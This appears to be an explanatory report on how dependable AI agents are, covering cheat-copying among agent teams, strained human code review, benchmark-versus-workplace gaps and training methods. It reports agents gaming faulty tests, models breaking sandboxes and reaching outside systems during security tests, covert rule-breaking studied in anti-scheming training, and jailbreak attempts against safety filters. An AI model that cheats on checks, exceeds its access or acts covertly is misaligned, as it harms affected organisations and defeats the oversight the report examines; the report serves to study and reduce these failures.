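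In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, which labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Part of that difference may come from the problems, since a problem that leads one agent to cheat will probably lead the next to do the same. But Vaid also planted cheats in the record to isolate their effect. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, and from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments.

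These results undermine the case for majority voting. If three copies of GPT-4.1 each independently cheat 9% of the time, a majority of them will cheat about 2% of the time. But if all three have seen the accepted cheat and each cheats 86% of the time, a majority will cheat about 95% of the time, which is worse than relying on a single agent.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer caught almost every cheat, but cheating still spread because the rejected code stayed where other agents could read it. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated as well. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it has passed hidden tests, and proposes that future research test whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops the spread. Removing the cheats that a reviewer catches would be easy, but it would be harder to keep agents from seeing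 each other's work altogether, since teams of agents are useful largely because they build on it.

Vaid's experiments all used programming problems with a faulty test, and most began with a planted cheat, so they don't show how often cheating spreads in ordinary use. The effect also varied widely. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but no agent cheated when the same networks worked on a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This supports Nadella's advice to use more than one model. However, Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a company can't assume that a particular developer's models won't copy cheats.

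### People as the last check

Human reviewers should make different mistakes from a model, but they have limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. Over ten months, their output rose from about 21 to 44 proposed code changes per developer per month. Because the company also had more active developers, the total number of changes roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half.

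| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

On these figures, the number of changes with no human review grew roughly ninefold, while the number with a written human comment grew by about two thirds, only a little faster than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, and dealt with the extra load by approving about twice as many as before without comment. Careful review seems to have grown with the number of reviewers rather than with the amount of code.

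Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the rate of fixes afterwards. He and colleagues treat these figures as coarse measures of quality. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught the errors that people would have caught, or perhaps human reviewers had not been catching many. The errors may also still be in the code, because developers reverse only the changes they know to be bad. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the changes and reviewed most of them, so errors that the writing and reviewing models share could get through without any person looking for them.

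This was a single company that had embraced AI more eagerly than most. Open-source AI projects show a milder version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and that the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with such a trace. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so a few very prolific accounts may explain it. Automated review may not relieve the pressure on people. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who had adopted AI review did not find it easier to keep up, though the teams with the heaviest loads may have been the most likely to adopt it.

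People who have time to check a model's output may still trust it too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence from medical diagnosis and other settings of automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output and discount contradictory information. The strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the outcome.

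*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) finds that people who get advice from AI are less willing to admit that they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. Incentives alone may therefore not fix the problem. This is serious for human review, because a reviewer who adopts the model's answer instead of admitting to being unsure provides no independent check and misses the chance to pass the case to someone better qualified.

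Better-designed review can help. According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people are less likely to rely on AI uncritically if they have to make their own decision before seeing its recommendation. This keeps the human check independent, but it means doing the work twice, which may not be worthwhile for routine tasks. Asking the model to explain itself takes less effort but is less dependable. Explanations can make people trust a wrong answer more, though they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task.

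### Which work is cheap to check

Checking takes little effort when people can describe in advance what a right answer must look like, and a computer or a person can quickly compare the output with that description. Formal proofs meet these conditions best. Many programming tasks meet them fairly well, if the tests are sound and the agent cannot see all of them. Outside mathematics and software, a traveller can check a flight booking by reading the date and destination, and a reader can check a quotation in seconds if the model links to the right page.

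Omissions are much harder to check for. To confirm that a summary of a 300-page contract leaves out nothing important, a lawyer has to read the contract, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. A program can pass every test and still contain a security hole that nobody thought to test for. It may take months to find out whether a medical diagnosis or a business strategy was sound, and even then the outcome may have had other causes.

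For work of this kind, a company can still let a model write drafts or take small, reversible actions, because an undetected error then does little harm. Limited permissions and a stop button help much less when the model is permitted to take the harmful action, nobody recognises the mistake in time, and the action cannot be undone, as with a wrong drug dose. In such cases, safety still depends largely on how often the model itself is right.

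## Whether test results carry over to real work

A model's success rate depends on the task, and most published rates come from tests rather than real work. If success on tests carries over, the rapid growth in time horizons means that agents will soon be dependable on longer stretches of ordinary work. Otherwise, horizons may keep doubling for years while people who delegate real jobs see much less improvement.

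### How test tasks differ from real ones

METR measured its trend on tasks with a clear goal, automatic scoring, and all the necessary materials supplied at the start. A mistake has no consequences beyond the failed run. Suppose an agent is tested on making a script run twice as fast, and the test checks the script's speed and output. An employee with the same job might also need to know that the finance team reads one of the script's intermediate files every Friday, which nobody wrote down. An agent that removes the file would pass the test, but at work it would disrupt the finance team.

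Such differences lower success rates. METR found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original study. In later work, their results dropped substantially when scoring covered the whole piece of work rather than only what a program could check.

Developers can also train models on any task that a program can grade, as one of the time-horizon study's main authors points out in an essay published by METR. To avoid overstating real performance, a benchmark would need tasks more realistic than the ones AI companies train on, which the author considers hard to achieve.

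But tests can also understate what agents can do. According to the same essay, METR mostly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in a year or two, which could bias the results against the models. Cotra, who also works at METR, describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, jobs that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than expected from the agents' measured horizons, though these jobs came with unusually exact specifications.

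The reliability gap exists even under favourable conditions. METR's task set had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably, a gap of about 53 percentage points. These tasks did not include the vague requests or undocumented files that can complicate real work.

The kind of work matters too. According to the METR essay, time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen than for software and research tasks, partly because models see poorly. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. This is odd because higher-paying jobs should generally take longer, and the essay's author does not know why it happens.

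*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* examines researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that agents do best on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Its author had GPT-5.4 grade METR's tasks on several such factors and compared the grades with how difficult the tasks were for agents. The results made the author more inclined to think that simple, measurable properties don't describe what agents are good at. So a manager can't yet use a job's features to work out how far to trust a benchmark score.

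### Tasks that need judgment

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues at METR tried to measure some of the work that automatic scoring leaves out. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared their performance with people's.

Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. It was relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, so METR's own verdict may be more qualified.

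The first task is close to real work because the judges were people who might have used the designs. A good evaluation has to measure something worth knowing and be hard to cheat on, and there is no answer key for designing one. But the number of useful designs is a coarse measure, because a design that needed an hour of repairs would count as a failure, the same as a worthless one. Models could therefore improve a good deal before the count rose above zero. The second task is easier to interpret because it has a human comparison, though philosophers often disagree about which arguments are good.

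Owen (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for the research group Epoch AI. His early evidence, from a test called InnovationEval, suggests that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D.

Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, thinks results of this kind show that AI is worse at tasks that are hard to check, but people wrongly conclude that it is also improving slowly at them. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on these tasks. He argues that checkability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on hard-to-check tasks but take longer. He also thinks that skill on checkable tasks carries over to harder-to-check ones. But he accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

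METR's two results don't contradict this, because they describe models at one point in time. But a couple of years is a long delay for someone who needs dependable judgment. If models reach a 50% success rate on some kind of judgment two years later than on comparable coding, the half-life model implies they would need another 22 months to reach 99%, assuming they improve at judgment as fast as they recently have at software.

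### What OpenAI and Google see in their own work

AI companies can observe their models doing real work because their own researchers delegate tasks to them all day. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

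Two months later the company published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on how much agents speed up its research and where their performance remains uneven. Agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The two announcements are compatible, because a system that sometimes completes a three-day task can still fail at more than half of three-hour tasks.

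Google was more cautious about the effect on its research. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of Google's models, found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

Naam compared the two companies' internal 80% horizons with estimates derived from benchmarks, and argued that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do at work. The ratios are his, and the hours and minutes are calculated from them.

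| At 80% success | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon on internal work | about 12 minutes | about 9 minutes |
| Benchmark-based estimate for the same model | about 6.6 hours | about 6.2 hours |
| Ratio for the same model | 33 | 41 |
| Ratio using the strongest models of September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

The last row compares the companies' agents with models that may be much stronger, so it is weak evidence on whether test results carry over to real work. The relevant ratios are those for the same model, and they are still very large.

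### Are the two sides measured alike?

Naam's benchmark figures are approximate because he converted them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Even METR's own time horizons depend heavily on its estimates of how long tasks take people. ErnestScribbler calculated that if those estimates were systematically off by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

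OpenAI and METR also seem to measure task length differently. OpenAI describes tasks by how long they would take researchers, who presumably know the project. METR times skilled newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff on a few problems. A task that METR rates at two hours might therefore take an experienced employee 7 to 24 minutes.

Impossible requests may matter as much. METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its tests, but nobody removes them from a researcher's daily work, where some requests depend on a file the agent can't open or an idea that can't work. Naam lists impossible tasks among the criticisms he has received. They severely affect an 80% horizon. If a fifth of requests are impossible at every length, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 80% of them however long they were, so it would have no meaningful 80% horizon.

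OpenAI's two figures hint that something like this is happening. Agents succeed 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks and 46% on tasks of roughly three hours. If success fell as steeply with task length as METR's data imply for GPT-5, a rate of 80% at 12 minutes would drop to about 32% at three hours. The agents therefore fail on short tasks more often than their results on long tasks would lead us to expect.

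Suppose that a tenth of the delegated tasks fail regardless of length. The agent's success rates on the remaining tasks are then 89% and 51%. A logistic curve through these two points has a slope of 0.77, close to GPT-5's 0.8, and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. Naam's ratio for OpenAI falls from 33 to about 13, which the difference in clocks could explain. The one-tenth failure rate is only an assumption, and the comparison of newcomers with staff covered very few problems. But the calculation shows that a ratio of 33 can arise even if the agent loses no skill between the test and real work.

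Even so, the internal figure of 12 minutes is a better guide than the benchmark's 6.6 hours to how long a task an OpenAI researcher can hand over with an 80% chance of success. Staff make unclear and sometimes impossible requests, and their employer pays for the time they spend. The benchmark figure is better for comparing models with each other.

Naam's claim about growth challenges the delay view more seriously than his ratios do. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. A difference in how task time is measured would not explain this, because it would shorten every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. If the slower growth continued, the delay before agents became dependable at work would be much longer than METR's data suggest.

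However, four months is a short period, and the tasks may have changed during it. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work, and that agents were succeeding at it more often. If researchers move on to harder requests as soon as the agents improve, the success rate on two-hour tasks can stay flat even though the agents would now do much better on last spring's requests. OpenAI could check for this by rerunning a sample of old requests with new models.

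The comparison also leaves out Anthropic, which Naam criticises for not publishing data as detailed as OpenAI's. He acknowledges the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead.

### Freelance projects

The best evidence that progress on tests carries over to real work comes from the *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent succeeds at a project only if evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the human professional's.

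When the index appeared, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The increase suggests that models are improving at more than what a program can grade.

The standard is demanding in that a slightly worse logo counts as a failure on the index, even though a client might accept it for a fiftieth of the price. But freelance projects are in other ways easier for agents than most jobs. A client who hires a stranger has to supply a brief and the necessary files, which removes much of the need for the undocumented knowledge that makes ordinary work hard. The project also has a clear end, and the freelancer has no further role after it.

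The score is also an average success rate, so it doesn't show whether an agent that did a project well once would do it well again. It doesn't distinguish a dull but usable video from a file that won't open, either.

How useful a 41.3% success rate is to a client depends on how easily the client can spot the failures. Suppose the client checks every result and pays a person to redo each failed project from scratch. Ignoring the agent's fee, delegation then saves money only if checking costs less than 41.3% of what the person would have charged for the whole project. In October 2025 the limit was 2.5%, so hardly any project was worth delegating. By this measure the agents have improved enormously in a year, although they still fail more often than they succeed.

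### More code and only slightly more software

Another way to check whether test results carry over is to look at how much work people finish. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, according to an MIT Sloan School of Management article on the study.

By the largest figure, programmers produced 2.8 times as much code activity for 1.3 times as many releases, or slightly more than twice as much per release. Some of the extra activity may have been wasted on code that didn't work. But a release also needs people to decide what to build, review the changes, and fit them together, and AI may have sped up these steps much less. Teams may also have put more into each release.

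The study therefore can't show that agents are less reliable at work than in tests, but it does show that measuring output at an early stage exaggerates the benefit. Most of the extra code may well be usable, as it seems to have been at the company He and colleagues studied. But a company with twice as many acceptable changes may still have to wait for the same two people to approve a release.

### What would settle the matter

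The evidence so far does not separate how often agents succeed from which tasks people chose to give them. A company could separate the two by recording every task its staff delegate to agents over several months, including the ones they abandon, and having people attempt a random sample of them. If experienced staff failed at a tenth of the sample, at least the agents' failures on those tasks would reflect the requests rather than the agents.

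Success rates alone would still not tell the company whether to delegate. If H is the time a person would need to do the task, the time saved by delegating it is

saving = H − b − c − (1 − p) · r

where b is the time to brief the agent, c the time to check its work, p its success rate, and r the time to repair a failure. If every failure has to be redone from scratch, r equals H and the saving is pH − b − c.

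Researchers may use agents constantly even though the 80% horizon on their work is 12 minutes, because delegating a longer task can save much more time despite a lower success rate. A 12-minute task with an 80% success rate saves about six minutes on average if briefing and checking take four. A three-hour task with a 46% success rate saves about 53 minutes on average, even if briefing and checking take half an hour. Both estimates assume that checking catches the failures.

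If the check misses one failure in ten, about 5% of the three-hour tasks end with an error that nobody has noticed. The saving disappears if such an error wastes an average of 19 hours of the company's work. A flaw in an experiment that other people build on could easily waste that much, so a study of real work would also have to check months later for errors that had since been discovered.

The METR essay puts the required success rate at 98% or more for tasks where reliability is critical and checking is hard. It also warns that a longer horizon need not reduce human effort in proportion. An agent that needs help half as often has a higher p in the formula, but it will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each rescue takes longer and r rises too.

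Measuring all this takes detailed records of how people work. The METR essay suggests using screen recordings or logs from programming tools to track how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking, and writing code themselves.

METR has begun to measure human time in a controlled setting. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

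Because the clock counts active human time, this figure includes the effort people put into checking and repairing the model's work during those hours. Random assignment also prevents the better model from looking worse because people give it harder jobs. But this was a small pilot with a single task, and a script's running time is one of the easiest results to measure. The method would be more informative with a sample of requests that researchers had already made for their own purposes, including vague ones.

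## Whether training can produce dependable behaviour

With better records of real work, developers would see where their models fail, but they would still have to train those failures away. Almost everyone agrees that training can make failures rarer, but it is still unclear whether a well-trained model becomes dependable in situations its training did not cover. The evidence differs between training methods.

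### Learning from people's preferences

In 2022 OpenAI turned GPT-3, which mostly continued whatever text it received, into an assistant called InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step process.

First, contractors wrote good answers to requests, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This took about 13,000 requests.

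Next, for some 33,000 requests, contractors compared several of the model's answers and marked which they preferred. The researchers used these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The scores should predict people's choices:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores three points higher should win 95%.

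Finally, the model answered about 31,000 requests, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the model towards higher scores. No person rated these answers, which keeps the method affordable but makes the score a proxy reward.

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only the supplied text, the rate of invented content fell from 41% to 21%. InstructGPT could also follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although its fine-tuning data contained very few of either. This is evidence that training can improve behaviour beyond the cases it covers.

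But InstructGPT invented things a fifth of the time, which is far from dependable. It also accepted false premises in questions and gave long, hedging answers to simple ones. Part of the problem is that comparing two answers shows which one people prefer, not whether it is right.

### Practice on problems with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems avoids this difficulty because a program checks each answer. According to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this method has become the dominant way to train reasoning models after pretraining. In the most common version, called GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times. The algorithm then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

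If a model solves a problem in three attempts out of eight, reinforcement learning should make it succeed more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that it does, but that it may do little else. They compared open models before and after this training. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given tens or hundreds of attempts. In one training run, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts fell.

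They also found that after training, there were more problems the model solved nearly every time and fewer it solved only 10% or 20% of the time, but also more that it never solved. An invented example with two problems shows how this affects the scores.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 30% | 90% |
| Success rate on problem B | 1% | 0% |
| pass@1 | 15.5% | 45% |
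| pass@256 | 96% | 50% |
| pass^4 | 0.4% | 33% |

The trained model is therefore better for someone who gets a single answer, but the original model is better for someone who can generate 256 answers and test them with a proof checker.

The algorithm can reinforce a right answer only if the model produces one. At a success rate of 1%, a group of eight attempts contains a right answer about 8% of the time. The other 92% of the time, the model learns nothing from the problem, while training on other problems keeps changing its behaviour.

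Other researchers dispute that reinforcement learning adds nothing new. Wen, Liu and colleagues object that pass@k gives credit for right answers reached by faulty reasoning, and they find that the trained models keep their lead when the reasoning must also be right. Yue and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They read the original model's solutions to 25 school mathematics test questions that were very hard for it, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. But the sample is small, and checking solutions by hand is impractical for large samples.

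Liu, Diao and colleagues conclude in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training on problems in a planned order. But *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning can constrain a model.

The strong claim that training never takes a model beyond its starting point looks doubtful for the best models of late 2026. A model fresh from pretraining seems very unlikely to have found Claude's part of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in any practical number of attempts. Yue and colleagues worked with models of at most 32 billion weights and left open whether much longer training would change the result. Still, better pretraining and tools also contributed to the recent proofs, which therefore don't show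 how much reinforcement learning added.

This dispute matters less for reliability than it might seem, because both sides agree that training raises pass@1. The size of the remaining gap matters more. For each of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, the trained model's pass@1 remained more than 40 percentage points below the original model's pass@256. Training had made the model regularly solve some problems it had previously solved only occasionally, but there were still many that the original model could solve and the trained model usually didn't.

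### Rewarding "I don't know"

A checker that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else gives a confident error the same score as "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is why models keep inventing facts.

The argument in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" begins with pretraining. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. The paper proves, in a simplified setting, that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model would be expected to get at least about a fifth of the birthdays it is asked for wrong.

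Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but the tests that developers compete on discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined marked answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining.

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, tell the model what it is, and make each error cost t/(1 − t) points. A right answer still earns one point, and abstaining earns zero. If q is the model's chance of being right, the average score for answering is

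q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when q is greater than t, so a model that maximises its score answers only when its chance of being right is above the threshold.

| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Average score for a 20% guess | Average score for an 80% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | +0.2 |
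| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2.) Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea from school exams. The proposal is new in stating the penalty in each question of the mainstream benchmarks, so that a model can learn to guess in a quiz but not when someone asks how many people a lift can carry.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a later version of the argument in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. To test how grading affects the appeal of a simple safeguard, they had four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but gave fewer right answers, so a developer who cared about ordinary accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. Stating the scoring rule in the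 question made the safeguard more attractive. This supports the claim about incentives but doesn't show that training on such a score works.

The first attempt to train a model to follow a stated threshold failed. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wu and colleagues picked a random threshold for each training question and stated it in the prompt. The model made things up less as training went on, but it declined to answer about equally often whether the threshold was high or low.

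A team at ByteDance has since found a likely cause. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) point out that GRPO subtracts the group's average from each attempt's score, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight attempts are wrong and the other four abstain. At a threshold of 0.5, wrong answers score −1 and abstentions score 0, so the scores lie 0.5 either side of their average, and the standard deviation is also 0.5. At a threshold of 0.9, wrong answers score −9 and both figures are 4.5. In both cases, dividing gives −1 for wrong answers and +1 for abstentions, so the nine-point penalty discourages wrong answers no more than the one-point penalty does.

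The team removed this division and scaled down the largest rewards and penalties later in training, because they made training unstable. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a small model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. Per hundred questions, wrong answers fell from roughly 26 to 10, and right answers fell from about 55 to 41. This trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a right answer does good.

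At 81%, accuracy is still well short of the 90% the user asked for. The shortfall is worst on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. Even the larger of the team's two models could answer only 8% of them correctly when it had to try them all. Averaged over all the thresholds, that model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 37 percentage points below the target, the same as after ordinary training. (A model that was always wrong would be 45 points below.) On difficult competition mathematics, the average shortfall went from 22 points to zero.

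The two results fit together if the model can partly tell whether its mathematics is sound but can barely tell whether it has recalled an obscure fact correctly. A penalty can make a model more cautious, but it improves the answers the model still gives only if the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) makes the related mathematical point that answering only above the threshold is the best policy if the model's confidence is well calibrated. Rabanser and colleagues found that discrimination had stagnated on GAIA, which is therefore an obstacle to this remedy too.

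### Searching for failures and training on them

Training on ordinary requests gives developers little chance to correct a failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests. In adversarial training, people or programs search for inputs that make the model fail. Developers add these inputs to the training data and repeat the search.

Redwood Research tried this as practice for high-stakes uses. Its system, described in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), had to continue a story by one sentence without injuring any of the characters. One model proposed sentences, and a second model, the classifier, rejected those that seemed to involve an injury. The researchers treated every injury the classifier let through as a catastrophe.

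Contractors first wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier missed. GPT-3 then paraphrased these passages to produce more. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. The three rounds added about 19,000 training examples.

After the training, contractors took about twice as long to find each new failure. The time rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it. The injuries that the classifier missed also tended to be less blatant. Before the training, it missed a passage in which a character says of someone's hand, "It's your only one!" Afterwards, the worst passage in a similar sample only implied that a character's father had died. But when the researchers attacked the classifier themselves with different tactics, they still found passages with direct injuries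 that it missed.

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary story passages. The classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after the training. This low rate came mostly from a very strict cut-off, which also rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages. The strictness did not noticeably reduce the quality of the stories, because the system could always propose another sentence. In many other uses, a rejected output can't be replaced so easily, and a hospital, for example, can't accept a system that rejects a quarter of correct prescriptions.

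Finding failures also becomes more expensive as they become rarer. Soon after ChatGPT's release, the blog Astral Codex Ten observed that Redwood had needed about 6,000 examples to halve the rate at which people found failures, and that another 6,000 might halve it again without the rate ever reaching zero. Ten halvings would cut the rate about a thousandfold, so a contractor who once needed 13 minutes to find a failure would need about 220 hours. Developers would then have to pay for thousands of such searches to halve the rate again.

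Automation makes the search much easier. Anthropic built filters to block requests for help with dangerous weapons, and trained them largely on examples that other models had written. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filters cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attempts to get past Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. This is a far larger improvement than Redwood's, though the two teams measured different things. However, 4.4% of the attempts still succeeded, and an attacker can try repeatedly.

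Developers can also search records of what their models have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

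Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three of the cases. The fourth was in a set of records that the company had overlooked in that search. The company then scanned about 481 million records with a simple filter and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter flagged. It found no other cases as severe.

Four in 481 million is not a failure rate, because few of those records gave the model any opportunity to break into something. This kind of search also happens after the harm, and it finds only what the reviewing model can detect. Unlike Redwood's method, though, it can reveal failures that no contractor would have thought to provoke, in this case by combining a false briefing with a live connection.

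### Written principles and the reasons for them

Adversarial training adds one case after another to the training data. Some developers hope that a model will handle cases nobody wrote down if it learns general principles and the reasons behind them.

According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI reorganised its published specification, the Model Spec, in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI removed much of its detailed advice on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. It is also exploring ways to train models to understand why the principles matter.

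Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which *THE Journal* described in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and it must fail a task rather than work around the rules. If the refund software is down, for example, an agent should report that it can't pay the customer instead of looking for another way into the payment system.

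Neither document shows that this approach works. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. OpenAI's new training methods are still exploratory.

The best measurement comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), which reports an earlier experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI. Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 to read and reason about written principles against covert action, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding important information. Across 26 tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

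A thirtyfold drop in the behaviour on unfamiliar tests is strong evidence that the training taught the models something general. However, the training did not eliminate the behaviour, and further testing found more of it. The models also often recognised that they were being tested, which explains some of the improvement.

Principles also have to compete with whatever else the training rewards. Suppose that an agent can't finish a task within the rules, that an honest report of failure earns zero, and that a workaround earns one point if the grader misses it and costs L points if the grader catches it. If the grader misses a share m of workarounds, the average reward for a workaround is m − (1 − m)L. Honest failure is the better choice only if

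L > m/(1 − m)

This has the same form as the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose for wrong answers. If the grader misses three workarounds in four, the penalty has to be more than 3 points. If it misses 99 in 100, the penalty has to be more than 99 points, and the ByteDance team found that penalties that large can destabilise training. Developers would do better to improve the grader, because one that catches half the workarounds needs a penalty of only a little over 1 point.

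### Fewer sandbox violations

The most striking recent improvement is that agents less often go beyond what they are allowed to use. Anthropic tests its models in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, which it has weakened so that a model can find credentials or files from outside. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used such credentials or files in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

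The 39% reflected a real problem. When the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access in 2026, in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2 is also better at finding security flaws, so it did not improve by becoming less capable. A twelvefold fall within a few model releases is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers can't correct this kind of behaviour, or that it must get worse as models become more capable.

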